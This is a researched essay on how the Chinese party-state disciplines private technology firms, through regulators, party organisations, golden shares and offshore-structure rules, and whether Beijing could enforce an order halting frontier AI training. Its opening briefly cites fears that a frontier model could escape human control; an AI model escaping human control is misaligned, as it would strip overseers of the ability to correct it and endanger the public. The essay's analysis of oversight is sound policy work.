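# How the Chinese party-state disciplines private technology firms, and whether it could order AI restraint

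## Who in China can give orders to a private technology firm?

The Chinese Communist Party rules China through the state. Its bodies direct government bodies and often share staff with them, so writers on China commonly call the two the party-state. Most of the country's leading technology companies are owned by their founders and private investors, and many of the investors are foreign. The party-state still has several ways to make these companies obey, including party organisations inside the firms, small shareholdings with special rights, regulatory campaigns, pressure on founders, and a system of permissions for AI services. Between late 2020 and 2022 it used several of these together against internet, tutoring and gaming companies, in what became known as the crackdown.

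That power matters more with AI, because some researchers and officials fear that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) could cause mass harm by helping someone build a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or by escaping human control. In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, expects that for now the most important measures will be those each government takes at home. If so, it matters a good deal whether Beijing could issue a restraint order, an instruction to all its frontier developers to stop or limit training, release or use, and whether they would obey it.

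### The Party above the ministries

The Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping, are at the top. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes how the leadership sets priorities, the State Council (the cabinet) turns them into policies and targets, and provinces and cities carry them out.

The Party directs state institutions partly from within, through a leading group of party members in each one. According to a commentary from the think tank CSIS, the premier, the vice-premiers and the state councillors all belong to the groups inside the State Council. The Politburo reviews the groups' work every year and approves their plans. Above the ministries, party commissions bring together the leaders responsible for a field such as finance, science or the internet. Their official purpose, according to Xinhua's *Xi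 chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), is to strengthen "centralized and unified leadership" over major initiatives. The Party has never published a definitive list of these commissions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*.

The most important commission for AI is the one for cyberspace, because its office is also the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Rogier Creemers, a China scholar interviewed in *In a League of Its Own* (Kuo 2023), describes the CAC as "one body with two nameplates", a state agency and a party organ, and thinks this gives it more weight than an ordinary ministry. Xi used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. Sheehan calls this "a quite direct line to real power".

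The CAC is not all-powerful despite its rank. Creemers describes years of disputes with the Ministry of Public Security over jurisdiction, which delayed data-protection rules, and notes that the CAC leaves most enforcement to local offices of uneven competence. Its central office in Beijing decides only the biggest cases.

### Who regulates what

Six bodies matter most to a technology company.

| Body | What it controls | Its hold on a technology firm |
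|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, personal data, public AI services | Sign-off before a generative AI service launches; data and security reviews |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Competition law, national standards | Merger reviews and antitrust fines |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, outbound investment, security review of foreign investment | Power to block a foreign purchase, and influence over funding |
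| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls | Licences to send controlled technology abroad |
| People's Bank of China, the central bank | Money, credit, payments | Licences for payment businesses |
| China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) | Share issues and listings | Approval to sell shares, at home or overseas |

Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries but never announced the role, and that outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works. The NDRC also houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. In April 2026 that office blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. The announcement was one line long, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*.

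Other ministries also oversee parts of AI. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles technical standards and industrial uses, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles ethical guidelines. The police and the intelligence service deal with cyber threats. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single body both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority across all these fields. The ability to test models lies mainly with institutes that have little power. The same analysis finds much the same gap in Washington. So no regulator is the obvious one to issue a restraint order. The order would have to come from above them, or one of them would need a new mandate.

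### Laws, rules, quiet instructions and campaigns

An order can reach a company in several forms, and they differ in who may issue them and whether anyone else can read them.

China's national legislature passes laws, which tend to be broad on purpose. Almén and Carlsson (2025), in *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses*, explain that legislators leave the wording open and let implementing rules settle what it means, while the Party, which does not legislate directly, sets the policy behind both. State Council regulations rank below laws, and below those are the rules of individual ministries, often titled "measures". For outbound investment, for example, a State Council regulation took effect in July 2026 and the NDRC's detailed measures followed on 1 December, as Global Times' *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) reports.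 China has no general AI law, however, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a regime that the CAC and other agencies have built mostly out of measures on particular technologies.

Agencies also issue lesser official papers known as "red-headed documents", after their red letterhead. They number in the millions by a conservative estimate, according to The Regulatory Review's *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* (2019), and American businesses in China have long complained about them. Many affect people's rights without going through formal rulemaking.

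Officials can also use window guidance, an unpublished instruction usually given by word of mouth. China's financial regulators have long used it to steer bank lending, and Dikau and Volz studied its use for green credit. In 2018 the Shanghai Stock Exchange promised to stop using it (Caixin, *China to End Verbal Guidance to Regulate Stock Market*, 2018), but the practice continues. In November 2026 the CSRC confidentially told lawyers that certain companies with holding companies abroad must move their legal home to China before they list overseas. The public learned of this only because people who knew of the guidance told Reuters, whose story AsiaOne published as *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026).

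Window guidance, which is unwritten, is strong where an official can withhold something the firm wants. The CSRC's instruction works because the company needs the CSRC's approval. Such guidance is presumably much weaker where the firm wants nothing. The courts are not the reason firms obey. In July 2026, in a case about antitrust compliance guidance, China's top court held that guidance which restates existing duties does not become binding merely because its wording is mandatory (MLex, *China's top court clarifies legal status of antitrust administrative guidance*, 2026). Window guidance is also often a first step before formal rules. The Diplomat (2022) describes a usual pattern in which regulators let a new business grow, hint when they see trouble, and write explicit rules if the hints fail.

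In a campaign, the leadership signals a new priority, and many agencies act on it together for a while, using whatever laws, rules and private instructions they have. The campaign itself is not a legal form. Campaigns can promote an activity as well as restrict it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* describes Xi's 2025 instructions on AI as the start of a campaign to build it faster.

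Cheng and Lim think outsiders overstate the role of command. They find that local governments win AI companies over with subsidies, tax breaks and selective oversight more than with coercion, and that the companies help to shape the rules. That is a fair correction, but the evidence is mostly about getting firms to do more of what they already wanted to do, so it is less relevant to a ban.

### Which part of a firm Beijing can touch

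China restricts foreign ownership in fields such as internet services, and its start-ups long depended on foreign money. The way round this was a contract. The web portal Sina pioneered it for an American listing in 2000, and Alibaba and Tencent followed, as Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) recounts. Foreign investors buy shares in a company outside China, and that company controls the Chinese business by agreement without owning it. The Chinese business is the variable interest entity, or VIE, though people use the term for the whole arrangement. In outline:

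```
Foreign investors and founders
    |  own shares in
Holding company, e.g. in the Cayman Islands
    |  owns
Subsidiaries in Hong Kong and mainland China
    |  control by contract, with no shares
Operating company in mainland China
    (licences, staff, data; Chinese shareholders)
```

"Red-chip" is the wider term, for any Chinese business under a holding company abroad, whether the link is shares or contracts.

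Beijing has a firm hold on the operating company. Officials can withdraw its licences, inspect its offices and summon its managers. They can also threaten the contracts on which the foreign investors' claim rests, since the investors may need a Chinese court to enforce them. Officials have much less direct power over the holding company. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* quotes a lawyer who believes that this weakness prompted the recent tightening.

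China has tightened control of overseas listings in stages. Before March 2023, a company with an offshore holding structure didn't need Chinese approval to list abroad. Now it does, and Caixin found that by April 2026 VIE firms accounted for only 28 of about 470 approvals and had waited far longer than others. The Manus case hardened attitudes because the Manus team had moved from China to Singapore before the sale. By the summer, a Beijing lawyer estimated in the Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle 'red-chip' structures* that regulators had asked 70 to 80 per cent of overseas listing applicants to unwind such structures. The November guidance went further for firms founded since the 2023 rules.

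AI companies are complying. StepFun, a Shanghai developer, dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026. 凤凰网's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story that Moonshot plans to wind up its Cayman company, buy out early investors' shares there and have them reinvest the money in the mainland business. Each such move brings more of a company within the state's reach, since an offshore structure can shelter money, subsidiaries and people outside China. It never protected engineers and computers inside the country.

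### The companies that build frontier models

Of the seven firms that matter most, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet groups that train frontier models alongside their main businesses. Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies with many foreign shareholders, while ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin, grew with foreign venture capital. The other four, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, are younger companies that exist to build AI.

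Founders dominate the younger firms. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces shareholdings through Chinese company filings, puts Liang Wenfeng's stake in DeepSeek's Chinese company at 81.6 per cent and Yang Zhilin's stake in Moonshot's at 51.8 per cent. At MiniMax, Yan Junjie owns less than a quarter of the shares but keeps control through extra voting rights. Eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2 per cent of Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax through a Cayman company with a variable interest entity (VIE) beneath it, as Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) notes.

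The big groups also finance their challengers. Tencent has invested in all four and in StepFun, and Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax. State funds also hold stakes, mostly small or indirect, in several of the start-ups.

An official who wanted to stop all seven on this list would have perhaps a dozen people to call, but the list is incomplete. WireScreen also counts StepFun among the leading start-ups and names Baidu and Huawei as established companies with their own frontier models.

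### What dependable power would require

Beijing has often forced individual companies to comply with its demands. An AI restraint order would have to bind every developer, because a single one that carried on in secret could defeat it. Suppose the order banned training runs above a set amount of computing. Beijing's power to issue it would be dependable only if that power passed each of five tests.

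An official body must have the authority to forbid the activity itself, not just a related step such as a product launch. In the example, it would need the power to stop a run inside a company's own data centre even if the company did not plan to release the model.

Officials must be able to detect the activity. For example, they would have to be able to tell that several thousand chips in a data center were training one very large model when the operator said they were answering customers' queries.

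An order to halt AI work has to bind every developer that could do that work, wherever its computers are. If Alibaba and Tencent stopped but a start-up kept training models through a foreign subsidiary, on chips rented in Malaysia, the halt would fail.

Many penalties arrive months after the offence, which is tolerable in a price-fixing case but too late once an AI model has been trained. The delay is worse for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. To deter training, the penalty must be one that the head of the company expects, when the training run is due to start, to exceed whatever the model could earn.

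In the first week, a firm could easily obey an order to halt. The halt would still have to hold six months later, when an American rival was selling a stronger model, investors were asking for their money back and a city government was worried about its new data centre.

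## What do Communist Party organisations inside private firms do?

Where a Chinese company employs several members of the Communist Party, they must form a party organisation inside it. Large ones are called party committees, and small ones are often called party cells. There is very little evidence that these organisations veto company decisions. There is better evidence that they pass information upwards, though most of it is indirect. Foreign critics of Chinese technology companies cite them as proof that the Party runs the companies from within. If a party organisation could veto a training run, or reliably report one, Beijing would have leverage over every AI developer without relying on licences or shareholdings.

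### What the rules require

The Company Law of 1993, in force since 1994, requires companies to set up party organisations in line with the Party's constitution and to provide what those organisations need for their activities. Almén and Carlsson note that legislators did not specify a role for the organisations and that the wording has not changed.

The Party constitution requires a Party organisation wherever at least three Party members work. According to *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Ma, 2024), an organisation with up to 50 members is a branch, one with up to 100 is a general branch, and a larger one is a committee. A firm with only one or two members can share a branch with neighbouring firms. Under the constitution, the organisation in a private firm must carry out Party policy, "guide and oversee" the firm's compliance with the law,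 lead the trade union and protect the interests of all sides. The constitution gives it no vote on products, budgets or research.

The constitution also binds only the Party's own members and organisations, so a company's directors can lawfully refuse a party secretary who asks for a say in decisions. Scott Livingston, whose work Almén and Carlsson draw on, suggested that the Party might get round this through a company's articles of association, or charter, which Chinese law makes binding on shareholders, directors and managers. For this reason, researchers often read charters to measure Party influence.

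In state-owned firms, by contrast, party organisations take part in major decisions, and since 2015 the leadership has required the firms to write this role into their charters. The strongest model clauses require the board to consult the party committee before it decides. According to Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, clauses of this kind in effect rank the committee's decision-making rights above the board's. A Party regulation made the party organisations' role in state firms binding in January 2020. Zeng (2026) explains in *From Party Policy to Law*, a study of state firms, that the Company Law first gave party branches formal authority over major decisions in 2024.

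The Party has asked less of private firms, but its demands have grown. In 2000 its Organisation Department, which handles personnel, told all private companies with at least three Party members to set up a party organisation. Enforcement was loose until 2012, when the Party's central leadership issued opinions that set the goal of covering every private firm. The opinions allowed local officials to send advisers to firms without an organisation and suggested that companies invite the party secretary to important meetings, but they gave party organisations no power over daily management. Ma finds that officials have seldom punished firms that failed to set up an organisation.

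In September 2020 the General Office of the Central Committee issued an opinion on private business, telling the Party's United Front departments, which manage relations with people outside the Party, to guide private companies towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". An earlier Party version of that phrase included the word "state-owned". Within days Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the Party-led federation of industry and commerce, called for party organisations in private firms to control personnel decisions, monitor conduct and carry out audits. The Nation's *What's Left of Communism in China?* likewise describes guidelines under which private companies must accept the Party's authority over human resources. More than four years later, Almén and Carlsson still could not tell how the expanded United Front role would affect private businesses.

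The 2020 opinion also called for a "backbone" of business people on whom the Party could rely "at critical moments". An order to halt AI training would surely be one. But that passage is about the loyalty of entrepreneurs, not about giving party committees a vote.

### How many firms have one

The Party had almost no presence in private business when the leadership began to worry about it. According to Ma, only 1.5 per cent of about 1.58 million private companies had a party organisation at the end of 1999. The commonly quoted figures for later years are 6 per cent in 2003, 21 per cent in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2017. For the 500 largest private firms, the commonly quoted figure is 92 per cent by 2020. The 73 per cent figure is often given a later date, perhaps because the Organisation Department published it in 2018.

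These numbers are less reliable than they look. The federation of industry and commerce gives 27 per cent for 2002 and 48 per cent for 2018, and neither figure matches the other series. Almén and Carlsson report one likely explanation for the gap between the recent figures: some counts may leave out companies that employ no Party members, which would raise the percentage. The official total for Party organisations in companies of every kind is also odd. It fell from 1.87 million in 2017 to 1.47 million in 2019, although nobody reported firms disbanding theirs, and was 1.6 million in 2023.

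There is less doubt about large internet companies. According to a 2021 official summary quoted by Ma, all 722 firms that the cyberspace administrations had listed as important had party organisations. It is less clear whether the younger AI companies have them, but a laboratory that recruits from China's best universities almost certainly has at least three Party members on its staff.

### Social club or chain of command

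Much of what party organisations do in private firms is mundane. Almén and Carlsson list sports events, singing and speech competitions, sightseeing tours and blind dates, often under an official political theme. Many owners distrusted the organisations because they knew how much power the Party had in state firms. To win them over, the Party has presented the organisations as a sort of extra personnel department that helps with hiring, staff welfare and workplace disputes.

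Owners can also gain from party organisations. Ma reports that internet firms with one face simpler procedures for bank loans, and that the party secretary can carry a firm's complaints to officials who may be able to fix them. Colin Hawes, who has written a book on Chinese corporations, argues that the entrepreneur benefits from the relationship more than the Party does. The firm pays its Party members' salaries, so they have good reason to put its interests first. But having a party organisation does not guarantee protection from regulators. Alibaba set up a party branch in 2000 and had 3,300 Party members by 2018, and regulators still gave it a record antitrust fine in 2021.

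Other writers see the same bodies as a means of control. China Observers' *Private Enterprise Under Xiconomics* groups them with state shareholdings and pressure tactics as reasons to doubt the independence of Chinese technology firms. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* describes a huge effort from 2021 to restore the Party's political authority across the economy.

A party organisation's role in a firm depends a good deal on who runs it. In about 77 per cent of the 722 important internet firms, a senior manager was also the party secretary. Among private firms in general, 64 per cent of party committee secretaries held senior management posts in 2021, according to the Organisation Department. This could mean that the Party places its people at the top of companies, or that companies place their own people at the top of the party organisation. Ma, drawing on the journalist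 Richard McGregor, writes that in the past, managers who doubled as secretaries put business first and repeated the leaders' speeches, while managers could easily bypass a secretary who had no rank in the firm.

Ma believes this has changed under Xi and that party organisations now influence who gets key jobs, but the examples are not very strong. At 37 Interactive Entertainment, a games company, 46 per cent of senior managers were Party members. But ambitious people join the Party anyway, and it's hard to attribute that share to the party organisation without knowing how many managers were members before. Ma's other example is a news portal in Wenzhou where members held 59 per cent of core positions. The portal belongs to the newspaper *Wenzhou Daily*, so it is not a typical private firm.

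Ma's account of the reporting chain is more persuasive. Since 2012, every province and nearly 80 per cent of prefecture-level cities have set up an Internet Sector Party Committee, which other industries such as textiles and cars do not have. Its head also runs the local cyberspace administration and is deputy head of the local propaganda department. The party secretary of an internet company therefore reports to the official who regulates what the company publishes. The company will take seriously a hint from that official about an editor or a moderation policy, regardless of what the constitution omits. Ma says this reporting chain lets the Party monitor content moderation, the hiring of editors and investment plans, among other things.

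The representatives of Swedish companies whom Almén and Carlsson interviewed had noticed much less. Some did not know whether their firm had a party organisation, and several confused it with the trade union. One compared party influence on business decisions to Jesus, saying "everybody has heard of him, but nobody has seen him". The owner of a small company where about a third of the staff were party members had set up a party organisation at the request of the staff and the local party committee. The owner called it a "box-ticking exercise" and had no idea what it reported to the committee.

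Foreign managers can't easily find out what their Chinese colleagues discuss at party meetings, and the Party has less reason to care about a Swedish manufacturer than about a company that shapes public opinion. Kasper Ingeman Beck, a researcher on Chinese corporate governance, told Almén and Carlsson that Chinese companies know very well what their party organisation is for. But he said only a minority of private firms with a party organisation have rules requiring the board to consult it before major strategic decisions. Those firms tend to be large, and to work with state companies or in industries where state companies are strong.

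### What companies wrote into their charters

Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for charter amendments between 2015 and 2018, and compared each amendment with ten model clauses that the government had published for state firms. The policy was compulsory for state firms, but they found no public statement from those years asking private firms to follow it.

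About 10 per cent of the state firms had still not complied by the end of 2018. Nearly 6 per cent of the private firms had amended their charters unasked. Among the private firms that did so, the clauses they chose were mostly cheap ones:

| Clause | Share of amending private firms | Share of amending state firms |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an internal party committee | 99% | 100% |
| Pay for party activities | 80% | 90% |
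| Board consults the party committee first | 37% | 74% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 23% | 66% |
| Management consults the party committee first | 14% | 41% |
| Chairman is also party secretary | 5% | 34% |

Only about 2 per cent of all the listed private firms had promised that their boards would consult the party committee. Private firms were more likely to amend their charters if a director or the chief executive had held a government or Party post of some rank, or if the state owned some of their shares. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that private firms mainly wanted to signal loyalty without giving the Party a fixed role in their decisions.

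The Party cannot always simply command state firms, because a charter amendment needs two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. When Tianjin Real Estate Development put one to the vote in January 2017, outside shareholders blocked it. The agency that oversees state firms then suspended amendments wherever the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. Four months later the company tried again and won almost unanimously.

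The figures for private firms stop at the end of 2018, and pressure on these firms has grown since. In December 2019 the Party and the State Council called on private firms to build up party organisations, and the General Office's opinion followed nine months later. The share of private firms with such clauses may well be higher now.

Companies have also come to use more political language in their documents. Almén and Carlsson cite a study by Joris Mueller, Jaya Wen and Cheryl Wu of the annual reports and charters of 4,089 listed companies. By 2021 more than 27 per cent of the companies mentioned Xi by name, and state firms did so more often than private ones. Some of this language comes from firms aligning themselves with the party before anyone tells them to.

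A charter records what a company promised, but it can't show what happened in the boardroom. The mainland listings also leave out the firms that matter most for AI, which are listed elsewhere or unlisted.

### What changes when a firm has one

A few researchers have tried to measure how party organisations affect what firms do. This is difficult because firms with party organisations tend to be bigger and better connected to begin with. Long and Yang (2022), in *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance*, addressed this by comparing companies just below and just above the membership threshold. These companies should be much alike, except that those above the threshold have to set up a party organisation. If an outcome jumps at that point, the party organisation is probably the cause.

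Long and Yang used a 2006 national survey of private firms and found that party organisations improved many worker benefits, including pensions, unemployment insurance and workplace safety. This is the best evidence that party organisations change what firms do. However, it covers firms with a handful of Party members, six years before Xi took power, when the Party barely enforced its rule on setting up these organisations. Pensions are also an easier case than a halt to AI training, which would threaten the business. Better pensions are official policy and only cost the owner some money.

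Almén and Carlsson cite other studies that point the same way. Zheng, Xie and Yuan, using data from 2004 to 2015, found that private firms with a party organisation did less to make their accounts look better than they were, especially if the chief executive was a Party member. Zhang and Liu found that profits fell at listed private firms in which the state had acquired a stake of more than 5 per cent. They attributed part of the fall to the party organisation that came with the investment, because the firm had to pay people to do Party work full-time. Almén and Carlsson consider the whole body of research strong evidence of Party influence over private firms. That seems fair for pay, hiring and bookkeeping, but none of these outcomes is close to a decision about which product to build.

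### Has one ever stopped a product?

There appears to be no documented case in which a party organisation inside a private Chinese firm stopped a product or a research project. The closest examples are attempts to give the party organisation a say in company decisions. In 2017 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China reported that some state-owned partners in joint ventures had proposed giving it a formal decision-making role. One of the Swedish interviewees recalled that a business association looked into similar stories around 2018 and found two cases. Joerg Wuttke, a former president of the European chamber, has said that some foreign companies let the party organisation have an operational say in major matters to stay on good terms with the Party.

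Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance employee, sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that a government-controlled special committee had "supreme access" inside it, as Fortune (2023) reported. Yu also alleged that the Party had a "backdoor channel" to American users' data. The judge dismissed the suit in December 2024 after finding that Yu had fabricated evidence and lied under oath, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok whistleblower asks Ninth Circuit to vacate sanction order* (2025). The false evidence was about whether Yu had signed arbitration agreements, so no court has ruled on whether the committee existed. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, refused in May to rehear Yu's appeal. It would be unwise to rely on Yu's testimony, which even if true would concern only access to data.

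A company would be unlikely to publicise that its party committee had stopped a project, so the lack of known cases proves little by itself. But such cases are probably rare, because an official who wants a product stopped can have a regulator call the founder. Working through a party secretary who is the founder's subordinate or deputy would be slower and less certain.

Party organisations might be more useful for finding out what a company is doing. Zheng, Xie and Yuan call each one a "nerve ending" of the Party because it has to report regularly to the organisation above it. If Beijing banned large training runs, some of the engineers needed for a secret one would be Party members, with a duty to the Party as well as to their employer. A regulator who inspects a data centre from outside has no insiders like these. But the reports normally go through the party secretary, who in most large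 internet companies is a senior manager and might well have approved the run. They then go to local bodies first, and central Party institutions deal with the Internet Sector Party Committees only through their local branches. A local official who had spent years attracting an AI company to the city might not want to pass on bad news about it.

Officials could also question employees directly. The small-company owner in the Swedish interviews assumed that any employee would answer a question from someone high up in the Party, whether or not the company had a party organisation. This would help uncover a secret training run only if someone in Beijing was already suspicious enough to ask the right person. Another interviewee expected a company's party organisation to grow suddenly if the company's work became critical to the Party. AI developers are the obvious candidates, and a larger organisation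 with a secretary from outside the management would be a much better source of information than those researchers have studied so far.

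## What power does a 1 per cent state shareholding give?

A party organisation has no formal vote in most private firms, but a state shareholder can have one. With a special management share, or golden share, a state body buys a small stake in a company, usually 1 per cent, and receives far more rights than a stake that size would normally carry, such as a board seat or a veto. Where the terms are public, these rights mostly concern what a platform publishes and who supervises it. None of those terms mentions AI research or computing power.

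### How the share reached private companies

Global Voices traces the idea to a November 2013 decision on national media by the Party's Central Committee. *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by the corporate-data company Sayari, says the aim was to let large media companies grow on private money, some of it foreign, while a small state stake preserved the government's influence. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* likewise describes the early shares as a way for the state to keep control while giving up majority ownership.

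By 2016 officials wanted to use the idea to take stakes in companies the state had never owned. On 18 May that year the media regulator urged the big video platforms, including Youku and Tencent's, to sell between 1 and 10 per cent of their shares to state media groups and to sign initial agreements within about three weeks. The new shareholders were to have a say in screening videos before publication, in investments and in senior appointments. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry figure quoted by Global Voices, said the plan appealed to officials because they could not punish a video site every day, and shutting one down at will would cause a backlash. The regulator advised the state groups to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, the Financial Times later reported. The best-documented deals since then have had similar terms.

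The next year the CAC added the share to its rules for online news. Any site or app that offers the public news or comment on current affairs needs a licence, and providers that meet the conditions "shall be subject to a special management share system" (*Internet News Information Service Management Regulations*, 2017, DigiChina's English text). The CAC left the details to later rules. The 2017 regulations also require each provider to have an editor-in-chief with overall responsibility for its news content.

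Companies seem to have accepted state stakes mainly to get the licence. A source told Reuters (2021) that officials had implied a company would find it easier to get one if it accepted a stake. ByteDance's news app Toutiao and three competitors got their licences within two years of agreeing. These rules don't require an AI developer that publishes no news to sell a share, but officials have gone beyond the rules. One of Reuters' sources said that by 2021 the CAC's investment fund had what amounted to a special management share in Full Truck Alliance, a trucking platform with large amounts of data.

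### What ByteDance agreed to

On 30 April 2021 ByteDance sold 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, its main Chinese unit, to WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology. Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) lists the buyer's three state owners as a fund that the CAC controls, the national broadcaster China Media Group, and the investment arm of the Beijing city government.

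The buyer paid about 2 million yuan, according to documents that the Financial Times saw. That price valued the whole unit at 200 million yuan, or roughly $30 million, although the unit held licences for two of the most popular apps in China. In return for this nominal payment, the buyer could name one of the unit's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

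According to the Financial Times, the unit's charter says that nobody can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief without the approval of Wu, the state's director. The charter also lets Wu chair a content safety committee inside the unit, or choose who does, and call a board meeting at any time. Wu has a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote Wu on some issues.

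The editor-in-chief of a Chinese internet company is in effect its chief censor. Sayari identifies ByteDance's editor-in-chief as Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of its party committee. So the head of the party organisation held a post that ByteDance could not fill or vacate without the state shareholder's consent.

Wu seems to have done little with the seat at first. In December 2021 a source told Reuters that Wu had an office at ByteDance but rarely attended meetings, and that the company usually dealt with the CAC directly. That was only eight months after the sale, so it may not describe what happened later.

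### Why the stake is in the Chinese unit

The 2017 rules bar companies with foreign owners from providing online news, so a group with foreign investors has to keep its news licence in its variable interest entity. If officials want a stake in return for the licence, they would naturally take it in that entity.

According to Bloomberg's source, ByteDance negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing unit instead of the holding company. A person familiar with the matter told Yang and Goh (2021) that the state's stake did not extend to the Cayman parent. It also did not extend to TikTok, which The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* places in a separate branch of subsidiaries. In 2022 ByteDance renamed the Beijing unit Douyin Information Service, partly to distance its global products from Wu.

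Sayari repeats press reports that Beijing took the stake to keep control of TikTok's algorithm after the Trump administration tried to force a sale of the American business. The dates do not fit well, because that attempt began in 2020 and Reuters' source says ByteDance agreed to the stake in late 2019. The stake also carries no vote in the company that owns TikTok, so it would have been a poor way to keep control of the algorithm.

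This gap also matters for AI. If another ByteDance subsidiary employed the engineers and paid for a training run, the state's director at the Beijing unit would have no formal say over the run, even if the data centre were in China.

The state's reach depends on how much of the company's business is in the unit where the state holds its stake. Weibo, a social media company, attributes about 86 per cent of its 2025 revenue to its variable interest entities, and the state's stake is in one of them, Beijing Weimeng Technology. Four employees hold the other 99 per cent of Weimeng and have signed their votes over to Weibo. The holder of the state's 1 per cent has not done so, and Weibo cannot vote those shares or force their sale. At Alibaba, the state's stake is in the entertainment business, which brings in about 4 per cent of the group's revenue, according to Global Finance.

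### The other platforms

At least four other large platforms have state shareholders of this kind, each with about 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary.

| Company | Date | Holder | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | A company that the CAC-backed China Internet Investment Fund owns | One of three directors; veto over certain content matters and future financings |
| Kuaishou | October 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Apparently a director; the company denies that the holder has a veto over business decisions |
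| Alibaba | January 2023 | A company under the same CAC-backed fund | Apparently a director, who has the same name as a CAC official |
| Tencent | October 2023 | A company with links to the same fund | Not public |

Weibo's terms are the most reliably sourced of the four because they come from its own annual report. Reuters' *China's Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business* reports that Kuaishou, a video platform, dismissed talk of a veto as "online rumours". The Standard's *State buys into Douyin Kuaishou* dates the purchase to 26 October. The Financial Times found the Alibaba stake in Chinese business records. Sayari is the only source for the Tencent entry, and the article it cites is about Kuaishou and was published eleven months too early to support the entry.

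Companies have some room to bargain over which state body becomes the shareholder. In early 2023 Tencent was pushing for one from Shenzhen, its home city, and the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai, according to the Financial Times. Both presumably expected a local government to be an easier partner than the national regulator. If Sayari is right, Tencent did not get a Shenzhen shareholder.

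### What the rights cover

The published rights cover content, the people responsible for it, and some financial decisions. No published term requires the state's director to approve a training run, a research project or a purchase of chips. ByteDance's charter comes closest, since a large data centre would presumably count as an investment plan. But the charter would apply only if the Beijing unit were paying, and the state director's one vote out of three would not normally be enough to stop the project. Weibo's state shareholder could veto future financings to block funding for an expensive project, but a profitable group could pay for it out of earnings or through another subsidiary.

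There seems to be no public case of a state shareholder using one of these vetoes. Global Finance quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor, as saying that the stakes in Sina (Weibo's parent) and ByteDance have enabled the government to "exercise veto rights over important corporate decisions". Zhang gives no example there, and may mean that the government holds these rights rather than that it has used them. As with party organisations, the lack of public cases proves little, because a manager who expected a veto would drop the proposal or clear it with the CAC beforehand.

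### Do the stakes control companies or protect them?

Some observers treat the shares as a means of control. In 2016 the exiled economist He Qinglian expected the state to use them to nationalise, in all but name, private companies in strategic fields. Feng Chucheng, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Reuters in 2021 that the shares hang over companies like a "sword of Damocles", reminding them that the authorities are watching how they handle data.

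Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School told The China Project that the government often just wants information and access, and that a stake of this kind means "a seat at the table" rather than control. Her account fits Wu's reported absence from meetings better than He's forecast does. It is also consistent with the government's having had trouble finding out what was happening inside these companies.

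Global Finance takes the Alibaba purchase as a sign that Beijing was replacing the crackdown with something milder. This is plausible, because for officials a permanent seat does less damage than a campaign that frightens investors, and for the company selling 1 per cent of a subsidiary is far better than losing its apps for months. But Weibo sold the state a stake before the crackdown began, and ByteDance completed its sale in the middle of it, so the share sales did not simply follow the crackdown.

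There is little evidence that a state shareholder protects a company. The CAC's fund bought into Full Truck Alliance around 2019 or 2020, but the CAC still opened an investigation into the company in July 2021. The competition regulator fined another Weibo unit three times in 2021 and 2022, although each fine was only 500,000 yuan. Feng told Bloomberg that a state-backed investor would not be enough to let ByteDance list its shares, because officials were worried about the data it could access. A friendly director might still give a company early warning of a new rule without outsiders knowing.

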